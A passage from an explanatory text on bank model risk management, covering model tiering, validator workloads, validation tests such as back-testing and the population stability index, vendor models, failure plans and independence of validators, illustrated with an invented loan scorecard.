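number of models × hours per validation ÷ years between validations

Take an invented bank with 3,000 models, 15% of them in Tier 1, 35% in Tier 2 and 50% in Tier 3:

| Tier | Models | Hours per validation | Years between validations | Hours a year |
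|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 400 | 2 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 1,050 | 160 | 3 | 56,000 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 40 | 5 | 12,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | | | 158,000 |

If each validator has 1,500 hours a year for this work, the bank needs about 105 validators. That is close to the average of 115 that RMA found at the largest banks in its 2024 survey. The intervals are also realistic, since half of RMA's respondents validated their highest-risk models every two years, and just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk ones every five.

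Giving every model the Tier 1 treatment would take 600,000 hours a year, or 400 validators. With tiers, this bank needs 105. Most of the saving depends on how few models are in Tier 1, because a Tier 1 model takes 200 hours a year, a Tier 2 model about 53 and a Tier 3 model only 8. If the bank had a third of its models in each tier, it would need 174 validators.

If the inventory grew by 20% a year and the tier shares stayed the same, the workload would double in about four years, and the bank would need roughly 218 validators. That growth is fast. It compounds to 44% over two years, and fewer than one in five banks of any type in Moody's survey reported growth above 50% over two years. But a bank could reach 20% a year without unusual effort by its developers. *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two developers per validator. At that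 ratio the bank would have about 210 developers, and each would have to add only about three models a year, net of models retired.

The figure of 105 validators also covers only repeat validations, but banks generally validate a model before its first use too. With the same mix of tiers, an average validation takes 136 hours, so 600 new models would require another 81,600 hours in the first year, or 54 more validators. A growing bank therefore needs many more validators than a stable bank with the same number of models.

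### Annual reviews and the end of the fixed timetable

Until April 2026, supervisory guidance limited how lightly a bank could treat its lowest tier. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC had asked banks to review each model "at least annually". This review was lighter than a validation. The reviewer checked whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation work was still sufficient, and could then confirm that work, update some tests or call for more validation.

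The 2011 guidance let banks match the rigor of validation to a model's materiality and complexity, but its request for an annual review applied equally to an email model and a scorecard. That request appeared in the same paragraph as the advice to fully validate models at a fixed interval, which may be why some small banks read that interval as a year.

If validators do the light reviews and each takes ten hours, the hypothetical bank spends 30,000 hours a year on them and needs 20 more validators. Half of those hours, 15,000 a year, go to Tier 3 models, which is more time than the bank spends validating those models.

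The agencies dropped the annual review in 2026, as the consulting firm Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. They now write that the timing and frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, data limitations, and "other practical constraints". A bank could argue that a shortage of validators is a practical constraint.

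The agencies also let a bank deem a model immaterial based on its exposure and purpose. The bank may then only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. For the email model, the bank might list it in the inventory, check each quarter whether customers who get the email open more accounts than those who don't, and note that the model needs a proper score if anyone wants to use it for credit offers.

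If the invented bank treated all of Tier 3 this way, it would save at most 27,000 hours a year, the work of 18 of the 125 validators it needs for validations and annual reviews. The monitoring would use up some of the saved time.

### What banks report about their tiers

Respondents to RMA's 2024 survey split their models almost evenly among high, moderate and low risk. Their high-risk share is much larger than the invented bank's 15%, but most of the surveyed banks were probably much smaller. According to ProSight's framework, a bank with about $10 billion in assets typically has 20 to 40 models. Many of those would be essential, such as the models that set reserves for loan losses or measure how interest rates affect the balance sheet. RMA found high-risk models concentrated in these areas and in anti-money-laundering controls. A bank with 3,000 models has the same core models plus many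 less important ones.

Banks reviewed low-risk models nearly as often as high-risk ones. The ProSight survey of 2026, which predates the new guidance, asked similar questions to RMA's:

| Share of institutions that | RMA, 2024 | ProSight, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review Tier 1 models every year | Over 90% | Over 75% |
| Review lower-tier models every year | Just above 80% | More than half |
| Validate Tier 1 models at least every two years | About 75% | About 75% |
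| Do not validate their lowest-risk models | No figure | About 30% |

The fall in annual reviews may reflect different respondents. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because ProSight elsewhere describes the same group as not validating its lowest-risk models on a calendar schedule. A bank in that group might still validate a low-risk model whenever the model changes.

The survey figures make the banks' complaint in *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* believable, since it is hard to justify reviewing every model annually on the basis of risk. But banks that call reviews excessive are judging their own controls, and they save money if the supervisor agrees.

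The reviews' findings would be better evidence. Almost 90% of RMA's respondents had discovered issues through reviews, though most said this happened less than half the time, and 68% had sometimes started an immediate validation because of a review. But RMA did not separate these results by tier, and the complaint is about the lowest tier. If nearly all the issues came from Tier 1 models, banks could drop most of the other reviews and miss few issues.

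Other evidence on tiers is hard to get. Global Credit Data, a consortium through which banks pool credit records, asked 18 banks in 11 countries how they assign tiers and check the results. It released the answers only to the participants, according to *GCD Model Tiering Survey Results Released* (2024). Neither RMA nor ProSight reports how often a low-tier model later caused a loss, which a bank would need to know to judge whether its cutoffs are right.

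Tier 1 models can also be poorly controlled. *Model Risk*, the overview of Risk.net's 2026 study, reports that many banks have no documented plan for the failure of a Tier 1 model. They validate models thoroughly before launch, but some, including large lenders, improvise when a model breaches its limits.

### Who benefits from a low tier

The head of personal lending would prefer the scorecard to be in Tier 2, because validation would take 160 hours instead of 400, the developers would have fewer questions to answer, and there would be less chance of a finding that delays a product. The lending department also supplies many of the facts behind the score, such as the size of the portfolio and how much the loan officers rely on the model. It could say that the officers review every refusal when in practice they approve the model's answer in seconds.

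The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a model's users are less likely to challenge an outcome that works to their advantage. Likewise, model owners will complain about a tier that is too high but have no reason to mention one that is too low. If a bank corrects only the errors it hears about, its models will gradually end up in lower tiers than they should.

The usual remedy is to have the second line set the tier, or at least approve it. The PRA makes owners accountable for having their models in the correct tier, and expects an independent reassessment of the tier at each validation. It also expects an informed party to review the tiering method periodically.

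These checks have gaps, partly because validators also benefit from low tiers. Moving 100 models from Tier 1 to Tier 2 would save the hypothetical bank almost 15,000 hours a year, the work of about ten people. Such savings will tempt a department that is short of staff, as most told ProSight they were. And if a bank reassesses tiers only at validation, it checks the models most likely to be in too low a tier least often. It rechecks a Tier 1 model every two years and a Tier 3 model every five, and it never rechecks a model it doesn't validate.

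US examiners may do something to discourage banks from placing models in too low a tier. In *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026), MathWorks, which sells modeling software, expects examiners to look closely at how banks classify models, now that so much depends on it, and to suspect that banks have lowered tiers to save work. It also points out that putting a model in too low a tier is the more serious error. A Tier 3 model wrongly placed in Tier 1 wastes 192 hours a year. An important model placed too low may go wrong after a light check, and the bank's own files will show that it decided to review the model less. That record might make managers more careful, though how much depends on whether examiners would treat the decision as unsafe or unsound.

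### Models that outgrow their tier

A tier that was right when the model was scored can also become wrong later. Suppose a bank launches a new type of loan with its own default model and puts the model in Tier 3 because the portfolio is only $20 million. If the portfolio grows by 60% a year, it passes $100 million during the fourth year and reaches about $210 million by the end of the fifth, when the next validation is due. By then, the bank has made most of these loans using a model that received 40 hours of review at the start.

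A bank can deal with this by setting triggers for a new score. A model might need one when the portfolio passes $100 million, when the bank changes the model's purpose or when another model starts to use the model's output. Problems with the model itself can also trigger a new score. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 49% of institutions said they re-evaluate a model's risk rating if its vendor does not meet their requirements for documentation, validation or testing.

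The portfolio trigger is easy to automate because the figure is already in the bank's accounts. Changes in use are harder to detect. At Bank B, the officers were supposed to weigh ten factors, but a new officer with 60 applications might look at the model's output first and consider the other nine only if that output seems odd. The model would then be doing nearly the same job as at Bank A, with no change in the portfolio, the code or the inventory entry. The bank would have to compare the officers' decisions with the model's output to detect the change. A risk score based on the model's official purpose won't reflect such misuse.

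### Faults that many small models share

Tiering assesses models one at a time, so it can miss a fault that many models share. Suppose 300 of a bank's Tier 3 models use the same payment file, which records missing payment histories as clean ones. Each understates losses by $100,000, which is too little to matter to a large bank, but together they understate losses by $30 million. The bank could put all 300 models in the correct tier and still have no validator looking closely at any of them.

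One remedy is to score the payment file as if it were a model. Its exposure would be the total for all the models that use it, which would put it in a high tier and give it a thorough check. The bank needs to know which models use the file to do this. But the 2026 guidance allows the level of detail in inventories to vary with model complexity, so the simplest models may well have the least detailed entries.

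Another is to sample. Each year the bank could draw 30 of its 1,500 Tier 3 models at random and give them a Tier 2 validation. That would take 4,800 hours, or about three validators. If a share *p* of the models has a fault, and a validator who examines an affected model always finds it, the chance that a sample of *n* models reveals the fault is about

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the payment file, *p* is 20% and the chance is over 99%. The bank could also count how many of the 30 models in the sample belonged in a higher tier, and so estimate how often its tiering goes wrong.

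Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If only 15 of the 1,500 models have a serious problem, the chance of catching at least one of them in a given year is about 26%. If only one model does, the chance is 2%. Raising that chance to 50% would mean validating 750 Tier 3 models a year at Tier 2 depth, which would take 80 more validators.

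## What a validation tests and how it ends

The loan scorecard is in Tier 1, so its validator has 400 hours to test it. The bank refitted the scorecard in March and has used it since under a temporary exception that expires on 30 June.

The developers submit a file with the scorecard's purpose, its data, its equation, their reasons for choosing these two inputs, and the results of their own tests. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted such files to be detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with the model could understand how it works and what its limits are. They also advised banks to reward developers for writing these files, since people who know a model well see little value in describing it.

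The agencies divided validation into three elements in 2011 and kept all three in 2026. Evaluation of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring covers the period after launch, when customers, products or markets may change.

### Design, data and sensitivity

The validator first examines the developers' choices. People who have missed payments or already use most of their credit plausibly default more often, and published research should support this. The validator also checks whether the developers tried alternatives, and whether the borrowers in their data, salaried customers with loans from 2022 and 2023, resemble the people who will apply.

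Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs a little and seeing how the output changes. For example, an applicant who uses 20% of the available credit has a default probability of about 3% with no missed payments and 7% with one. The bank's cutoff is 5%, so one missed payment turns an approval into a refusal. The validator tries other values and finds that the bank accepts applicants with no missed payments if they use less than about 42% of their credit. It accepts those with one missed payment only if they use less than about 6%, and it refuses everyone with two.

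Most decisions therefore depend heavily on one number from the payment file, so the validator checks how the bank produces it and finds that the file contains a zero for anyone with no payment history. For an applicant with no history who uses 30% of the available credit, the model estimates a default probability of 3.7%, and the bank approves the loan. If such applicants behave like borrowers with one missed payment, the probability should be 8.7%, and the bank should have refused the loan.

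Extreme values can expose other faults. An applicant without a credit card has a limit of zero, so the share of the limit in use is zero divided by zero, and the software has to substitute another value. The validator should also vary the inputs together. In this equation, a missed payment adds 0.9 to z whether the applicant uses 10% of the limit or 90%. If missed payments are a much worse sign in people close to their limits, the equation cannot reflect that. The validator can test for this difference by adding a term that multiplies the two inputs.

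In 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies put less weight on theory. They now write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction "may be important for some models", and that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. This suits machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs, because nobody has a theory for each input. It also makes validation depend more on the quality of the comparison.

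### Benchmark models and second versions of the code

A benchmark model is an alternative whose outputs the validator compares with those of the model under review. Suppose the validator compares a scorecard with a credit bureau's score for 5,000 recent applicants. The two lead to the same decision for 4,600. The validator reviews a sample of the other 400 and finds that many have no payment history.

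A more sophisticated benchmark model fitted to the bank's own payment file would have learned from the same false zeros and would probably have agreed with the scorecard about these applicants. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match between a model and its benchmark can give a bank false comfort. They also noted that a difference doesn't prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is itself a prediction.

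A validator can test the code the same way, by having someone else write a second version and comparing the results. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 trading strategies through five programs that replay a strategy on past prices. With no trading costs, all five programs gave identical results. With costs, they differed by less than 0.75 percentage points for 12 of the strategies, but by up to 3.71% in total return for strategies that traded heavily. A validator who compared the programs only without costs would have missed these differences. The researchers also found seven undocumented defects in three programs they examined during quality control, including a default setting that divided the user's commission rate by 100.

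### Predictions against outcomes

A back-test compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period whose data the developers did not use. Developers usually also test a model on a holdout sample, which is a set of records they set aside before fitting it. The Federal Reserve and OCC did not accept this as a substitute for a back-test, and the scorecard illustrates why. Few of the bank's borrowers in 2022 and 2023 lacked a payment history, so a random holdout sample from those years would also have contained few such borrowers.

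The validator instead takes 10,000 loans from 2024 that the scorecard would have approved, and whose first year is now over. The figures are invented:

| Predicted default probability | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2.5% | 4,000 | 84 | 90 |
| 2.5% to 3.5% | 4,000 | 120 | 131 |
| 3.5% to 5% | 2,000 | 84 | 139 |

Chance alone would often produce differences like those in the first two rows. In the third row, the typical chance error is about 9 defaults, but the model is off by 55. The validator splits these 2,000 loans by payment history and finds that most of the error comes from the 600 borrowers with none. They had 75 defaults, where the scorecard predicted about 25. The other 1,400 borrowers had 64 defaults, close to the predicted 59.

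The scorecard still ranks the three groups correctly, which might be enough for a bank that only wanted to know whom to lend to first. This bank also uses the probabilities to forecast losses, and with 360 defaults instead of the predicted 288, its forecast is a fifth too low. The agencies advised using several tests because some are better at checking a model's ranking and others at checking its accuracy.

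Outcomes analysis in lending can't cover rejected applicants, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. If the scorecard gives an applicant a 25% chance of default when the true figure is 4%, the bank turns away a good customer, and no back-test on its own loans will reveal the error.

### Counting exceptions over 250 trading days

Supervisors prescribe one back-test in precise terms and penalize banks whose models fail it. It applies to value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading positions. If a 99% value-at-risk model estimates a $10 million loss for tomorrow, the bank should have a 1% chance of losing more than that. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions a year.

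The test goes back to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Under the current standard, the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank with zero to four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone, and the supervisor multiplies its modeled capital requirement by 1.5. A bank with five to nine exceptions is in the amber zone, where the multiplier is between 1.70 and 1.92. A bank with ten or more is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model to calculate that requirement.

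If the days are independent and each has a probability *p* of an exception, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up these chances gives the odds of landing in each zone. The figures come from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

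| True chance of an exception per day | Average exceptions per year | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. If half of all banks have an accurate model and the other half have one with twice as many exceptions, a bank in the green zone has a 67% chance of having the accurate one, compared with 50% before the test.

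Moving the cutoff makes one error less likely and the other more likely. The Basel Committee found no number of exceptions that made both errors unlikely, so it created the amber zone, where supervisors should encourage a bank to supply more information about its model before they act.

More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, a cutoff of 15 exceptions would wrongly fail an accurate model about 8% of the time and wrongly pass the model with a 2% exception rate about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years. By then the bank will probably have changed the model and will certainly hold different positions. If the model was bad, the bank will have relied on it throughout that time.

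The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, which they often aren't. A bank with four exceptions in a year is in the green zone even if all four came in one week. Such a cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become more volatile, and it is most harmful when the bank is least able to withstand it. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore advised banks to look for clusters of exceptions as well as count them.

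The number of exceptions also depends on how the bank measures its losses. A trading desk's fees can offset a loss and hide an exception, while trades made during the day can cause a loss that the model wasn't designed to predict. The Basel Committee requires banks to count exceptions twice, once using actual profit and loss and once using the profit or loss they would have made by keeping the previous evening's positions. The higher count applies. A day for which the bank can't produce a figure also counts as an exception, so missing data can't lower the count.

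US banks subject to the market risk rule count exceptions once a quarter over the preceding 250 business days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Successive counts therefore share about three-quarters of their days, and one bad week affects the result for a year.

Basel's limits for a single trading desk are looser. A desk loses the right to use its model for capital purposes if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the Committee's probabilities, a desk whose model has a true exception rate of 4% at the 99% level, four times what it should be, would stay within the limit of 12 about 80% of the time.

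Each desk must also pass a test that compares the daily profit or loss calculated by its risk model with the figure from the bank's main pricing systems. The desk fails if the correlation over 250 days is below 0.7. This benchmark comparison uses evidence from every day, whereas a count of exceptions gets most of its information from a few bad days. It can show that the risk model leaves out something important about the desk's positions, but not whether the model's forecast of tomorrow's range of losses is right.

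### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

A bank can check a trading model against results every evening, but the scorecard predicts default within a year, so the bank has to wait a year to see whether a prediction was right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks meanwhile check whether current applicants still resemble the people in the development data. If they do not, the bank has reason to doubt the predictions before any loan has defaulted.

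The usual measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into bins and adds up, over the bins,

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

where *e* is the expected share of applicants in the bin, *a* is the actual share and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the bank sets its bins so that each held a quarter of the applicants in the development data:

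| Predicted default probability | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means some change that the bank should look into, and above 0.25 means a major shift. The scorecard's index of 0.23 is near the top of the middle range.

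These thresholds come from a rule of thumb, which du Pisanie and colleagues attribute to Lewis. They say such rules are hard to justify statistically. One reason is that the thresholds ignore the number of applicants. If the population hasn't changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With four bins, the index would therefore exceed about 0.26 by chance 5% of the time if there were 30 applicants, and about 0.0008 if there were 10,000.

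A bank could use the chi-square test instead of the fixed thresholds, but large samples make that test too sensitive. With 10,000 applicants, it would flag a shift of one percentage point between bins, which hardly matters to a lender. The researchers suggest measures of the size of the change, including the overlap between the two distributions. In the example, the overlap is 80%, a figure managers can interpret without understanding logarithms.

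None of these measures shows how the change affects the bank's losses. Suppose the average default probabilities in the four bins are 2%, 4%, 8% and 22%. The shift in the table lowers the average from 9% to 5.8%. If the new shares had been reversed, with 40% of applicants in the riskiest bin and 10% in the safest, the average would have risen to 12.2%, and the index would still be 0.23.

Even a shift toward safer applicants may be bad news, because an influx of people with no payment history would look like an influx of people who had never missed a payment. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the index cannot distinguish a change in customers from a change in how the bank measures them. In their example, a new lender looks up everyone's credit record for marketing. Every record now shows one more inquiry, so a scorecard that treats inquiries as a sign of risk rates everyone as riskier,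 although nobody's finances have changed.

The index also misses anything that isn't in the data. If a recession makes the same kinds of people more likely to default, the index stays at zero. Banks therefore also monitor how often loan officers override the scorecard. If officers often refuse applicants whom the scorecard would accept, or if their overrides regularly turn out better than its decisions, they probably know something that the scorecard should include. Banks monitor the software too, since someone may have changed the code or the data feed after the validator tested it. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to log every code change and allow only approved people to make changes.

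### Models that outcomes cannot settle

For some models, waiting a year for outcomes wouldn't help with validation. Suppose a bank has loans to 200 large, financially strong companies, and its model gives each a 0.1% chance of default per year. If the model is right, the chance of seeing no defaults in a year is 82%. If the true rate is three times as high, the chance is still 55%. A year without defaults is the most likely result in both cases and is only weak evidence of which rate is right.

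The bank would need about 3,000 company-years without a default, or 15 years with this portfolio, to establish with 95% confidence that the default rate is no higher than 0.1%. Even that assumes the companies default independently, but recessions tend to hit many at once. If a model forecasts losses in a severe recession, the bank can't compare the forecast with actual losses until such a recession happens, and it wants to know about errors before then.

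The Federal Reserve and OCC still wanted banks to back-test models with long horizons, but also to use evidence that arrives sooner. For five-year loans, an early warning might be the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. If that share was 2% among earlier borrowers and is 4% among new ones, the bank has reason to examine the model long before the loans mature. The agencies called such measures complements to back-testing, not substitutes, because early missed payments predict eventual losses imperfectly.

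Banks can also pool their records. Ten banks with 200 such companies each would collect 3,000 company-years in 18 months if they all lent to different companies. The pooled data is useful to a bank only if the other banks' borrowers resemble its own. Without enough data, validators rely on benchmark models, sensitivity tests and extreme scenarios. These tests can expose an unreasonable model, such as one that predicts smaller losses when unemployment rises, but they can't establish that a reasonable-looking forecast of 6% losses is better than one of 9%.

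Such a sign-off is therefore mostly a judgment about design. In 2011 the agencies wanted senior managers to be fully informed when the bank couldn't use a key test. The Federal Reserve listed ways to limit the harm, such as adjusting the model's output, restricting its use and using other models alongside it. A bank could also hold extra capital against model error.

A margin of caution can be too small or too large. A bank might use the worst 0.1% of outcomes instead of the worst 1%, but if it fitted the distribution to data from calm markets, the resulting estimate may still be too low. The agencies wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed. They also warned that too much conservatism leads users to discount the model's results.

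### Vendor models with hidden code

A bank that buys a credit score from an outside company may never see the equation behind it. In 2011 the agencies still expected the bank to validate its own use of the score. They wanted banks to require evidence from the vendor on how it built and tested the model, what data it used and where the model might not work. The 2026 guidance treats validation by an outside party as an alternative to in-house validation.

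A validator who doesn't have the code can still submit invented applicants who differ in one respect and see how the score changes. This works well for a model with two inputs, but with 30 inputs, even two values for each would produce more than a billion combinations. The validator can test only a tiny fraction of them and has to guess where the problems might be.

Testing the score on the bank's own customers is more informative. A vendor may have built its score on borrowers from the whole country, while the bank lends mainly to farmers in two states. The validator can score the bank's past borrowers and check how many in each score band defaulted, as with the scorecard. The scores must be those the vendor would have given the borrowers when they applied, because a score calculated today already reflects any later missed payments.

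Vendors also update their products. A bank can score the same 500 invented applicants every month. If any score changes, the vendor has changed the model, and the validator can ask why. If the bank itself adjusts the vendor's settings to suit its customers, the agencies expect it to document and justify those adjustments and to evaluate them as part of the validation.

Like a developer's file, a vendor's documents come from someone who wants the model to pass. For an in-house model, the bank's validator can at least ask a colleague for the raw data. How much a vendor provides depends on the contract and on how much it values the customer, so a small bank may have to decide whether to use a score when it can test the model's outputs but can't examine how the model produces them.

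### Approval, limits and rejection

By mid-June the scorecard's validator has enough evidence to write a report. Under the 2011 guidance, the report should start with a clear summary of the model's purpose, its main limitations and the results, because the people who decide on the model's use may not be statisticians. The validator records the false zeros as a serious finding and the missing treatment of applicants without credit cards as a minor one.

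The bank approves the scorecard with limits. It could have approved it for its stated purpose without limits if the tests had found nothing important. The restriction to salaried applicants stays, and loan officers decide on all applicants with no payment history until the developers fix the payment file. If these applicants make up 6% of the 40,000 a year, the officers have about ten extra cases each working day. The head of personal lending has until 30 September to fix the problem.

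Another option is an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. The bank could treat everyone with no history as if they had missed one payment. This is quick, and it would have caught many of the bad loans from 2024. But nobody has tested whether one missed payment is the right equivalent, and a temporary adjustment that works well enough removes the pressure to fix the model. In 2011 the agencies wanted someone independent to review such adjustments. In 2026 they listed overlays, along with adjusting or redeveloping the model, as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected, and left the choice to the bank's policy.

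Rejection is for faults that developers can't repair within the model's framework. If two inputs weren't enough to tell good borrowers from bad ones, for example, cleaning the payment file would not help. In 2011 the agencies wrote that a bank should reject such a model. The 2026 guidance refers to corrective action and redevelopment but not to rejection, though banks can still reject models.

The developers return in September with a scorecard that has a separate input for people with no history. This is a material change, so it needs validation too. The validator runs the old and new versions on the same past loans and compares both with the actual defaults. The agencies advised in 2011 that if the new version is no better, it probably needs further changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaces the old one.

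### Use before validation is finished

The bank had been using the scorecard since March, before any of this was known. For a model in this position, the 2011 guidance suggested a deadline for the validation and limits on the model's use. If a lack of data made the necessary tests impossible, the bank was to document this, tell users and senior managers, and find other controls to compensate for the uncertainty.

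In 2026 the agencies are more permissive about using a model before it is validated. Validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but circumstances such as an urgent business need may require the bank to start sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies no longer mention a deadline, so a bank could follow the new text and still use a model for years without finishing its validation, as long as it could defend its controls.

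Controls during this period have to limit the number of decisions, because the bank can't undo them. The scorecard handles 40,000 applications a year, or about 10,000 in three months. If the bank approves half and lends an average of $10,000, it has made $50 million of loans by the time the validator reports. A cap of 1,000 loans a month would have kept the total to $30 million. Sending applicants with unusual records to a loan officer might have helped more, although in March nobody knew that a blank payment history was the kind that mattered.

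### Plans for a model that fails

A bank can approve the scorecard without deciding what to do if it later fails. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that many banks have no documented failure plan, even for Tier 1 models. A bank without a written plan may still respond well if experienced staff know what to do, but those staff may be on leave or may disagree with the head of lending about whether the model has failed.

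A survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, offers weaker evidence of the same problem in AI models. It asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reports that 34% chose procedures for shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates these results because respondents named only their bank's weakest area, and a bank can have a shutdown procedure that is weaker than its other controls. The 72% also combines two groups that named different gaps, so it does not describe banks that lack both.

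In their guidance, US agencies have never asked banks for a complete failure plan for every important model. In 2011 they asked for procedures for responding to problems found in monitoring, and for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. In 2026 they kept a general reference to response procedures but dropped the contingency plans for vendor models.

For the scorecard, a plan would need a trigger, such as early missed payments at twice the expected rate, and the name of someone who can stop the model without the lending department's agreement. It would also need a fallback. If loan officers decided all 40,000 applications a year, they would face 160 each working day. At 20 per officer, the bank would need eight officers who know how to assess a loan without a score. The bank could instead return to the previous scorecard, if someone has kept its code and data feeds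 working.

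## Independence and effective challenge

The scorecard's validator found the false zeros, reported them and persuaded the bank to limit the model's use. Another validator might have missed them, kept quiet or lost the argument with the head of personal lending. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC made "effective challenge" a guiding principle of their guidance. Under their definition, objective, informed people must analyze a model critically and get it changed where needed.

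### Incentives, competence and influence

The agencies wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. If any of these is missing, the false zeros can remain after a validation.

Suppose the validator's bonus depends on how much the bank lends. He finds the zeros in April and knows that a serious finding would hold up thousands of loans, so he records "minor data issues" and recommends approval. He has the skill to find the fault and the authority to stop the model, but no incentive to stop it. Even without such a bonus, he might be lenient if he hoped to transfer to the lending department next year.

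Suppose the validator has no stake in the outcome and the full backing of the chief risk officer, but she trained as a physicist and has never worked with payment files. She checks the equation and the code and finds them correct, but she assumes a zero in the missed-payments column means the borrower missed none. The agencies wanted validators to know the line of business as well as the mathematics, and only knowledge of the business would have helped her catch this mistake.

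A validator without influence may do everything right and still not change what the bank does. He finds the zeros, calls them serious and recommends that loan officers decide the affected cases. The head of lending replies that there is no budget for that this year. The validator's manager, who is two ranks below the head of lending, drops the matter, and the bank keeps approving the loans.

Of these failures, only the lack of influence shows up in the bank's files, as an overdue finding. A validator who lacks incentives or competence writes a clean report that looks much like the report on a good model.

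Strength in one condition does little to make up for weakness in another. If validators find 90% of serious faults, report 90% of those and get half of the reported faults fixed, the bank fixes about 41% of its serious faults. Validators who found every serious fault would raise that only to 45%. If the bank instead kept its existing validators and fixed 90% of the faults they reported, it would fix about 73%.

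### Why users make weak challengers

Loan officers and traders work with models every day and have a strong interest in some of the results. In 2011 the agencies welcomed their questions, because a manager who dislikes a model's output can force its developers to justify their assumptions. But the agencies did not want banks to rely on users for challenge. Users may not care about a model that barely affects their department's results, or may regard any change as expensive. They tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay. They also seldom question results that favor them, and may take a run of such results as proof that the model is sound.

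In *The Importance of Excel* (2013), the law professor James Kwak concluded that banks should expect value at risk to be systematically too low, though nobody knows by how much. He reasoned that when a value-at-risk model overstates risk, it prevents traders from making large bets, so they have it inspected and somebody finds the error. When the model understates risk, the traders can bet more and nobody complains.

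Suppose developers make 100 errors, half of which overstate risk and half of which understate it. Users get 80% of the overstatements corrected but only 20% of the understatements. That leaves 10 overstatements and 40 understatements, even though the developers were unbiased. A validator who then finds half of the remaining errors, whatever their direction, leaves 5 overstatements and 20 understatements, so four in five errors still understate risk. To correct this bias, validators have to examine the results that users like more closely than the results they dislike.

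Model users can still help detect one kind of lending error, a scorecard's refusal of good customers. Back-tests miss these refusals, but loan officers who lose business because of them may well complain.

### Reporting lines, pay and the power to stop a model

Banks use several arrangements to create these conditions, the most visible of which is a separate reporting line. If the head of lending sets a validator's pay, the validator has to criticize that person whenever they report a serious finding. Large banks therefore usually place validators under a chief risk officer. However, validators who work far from the lending business learn less about payment files.

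The agencies wrote in 2011 that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They considered separation neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Developers and users could do some of the validation work, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did additional work.

They also suggested tying validators' pay and performance reviews to how good, critical and unbiased their validations are. Quality is hard to measure, however. Paying validators for each finding will lead them to report trivial problems such as misspelled variable names, and paying them more for finishing on time will lead them to avoid difficult questions. A bank could have a second team repeat a few validations each year and compare the results, but repeating one for a Tier 1 model might take another 400 hours.

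A validator who can only advise must persuade the head of lending to stop using a model. If control staff can restrict the model's use, the limit stays in place until the head of lending persuades someone to lift it, and the bank makes fewer doubtful loans in the meantime. The power to restrict models loses much of its value if senior managers grant an exception whenever a department asks.

If the two sides can't settle a dispute, the validator can escalate the finding to the head of validation, who can take it to the chief risk officer, a risk committee and finally the board. Each step strains relations with colleagues whose cooperation the validator will need for the next review. Escalation also depends on the people at the top wanting to hear about problems, so the agencies listed support from higher levels of management as a source of influence.

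Internal auditors check the validators. In 2011 the agencies said auditors should evaluate the validators' "objectivity, competence, and organizational standing", which are close to the three conditions for effective challenge. The agencies also said that auditors who had done validation work themselves should not assess the overall framework. An auditor with no modeling experience can confirm that a report exists and that its author works in the right department, but can't tell whether the physicist should have recognized the zeros.

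### A record of models changed

The agencies proposed that a bank could demonstrate influence through a pattern of cases in which validation had led to appropriate changes in a model or its use. Such a record is harder to fake than an organization chart, but it needs careful reading.

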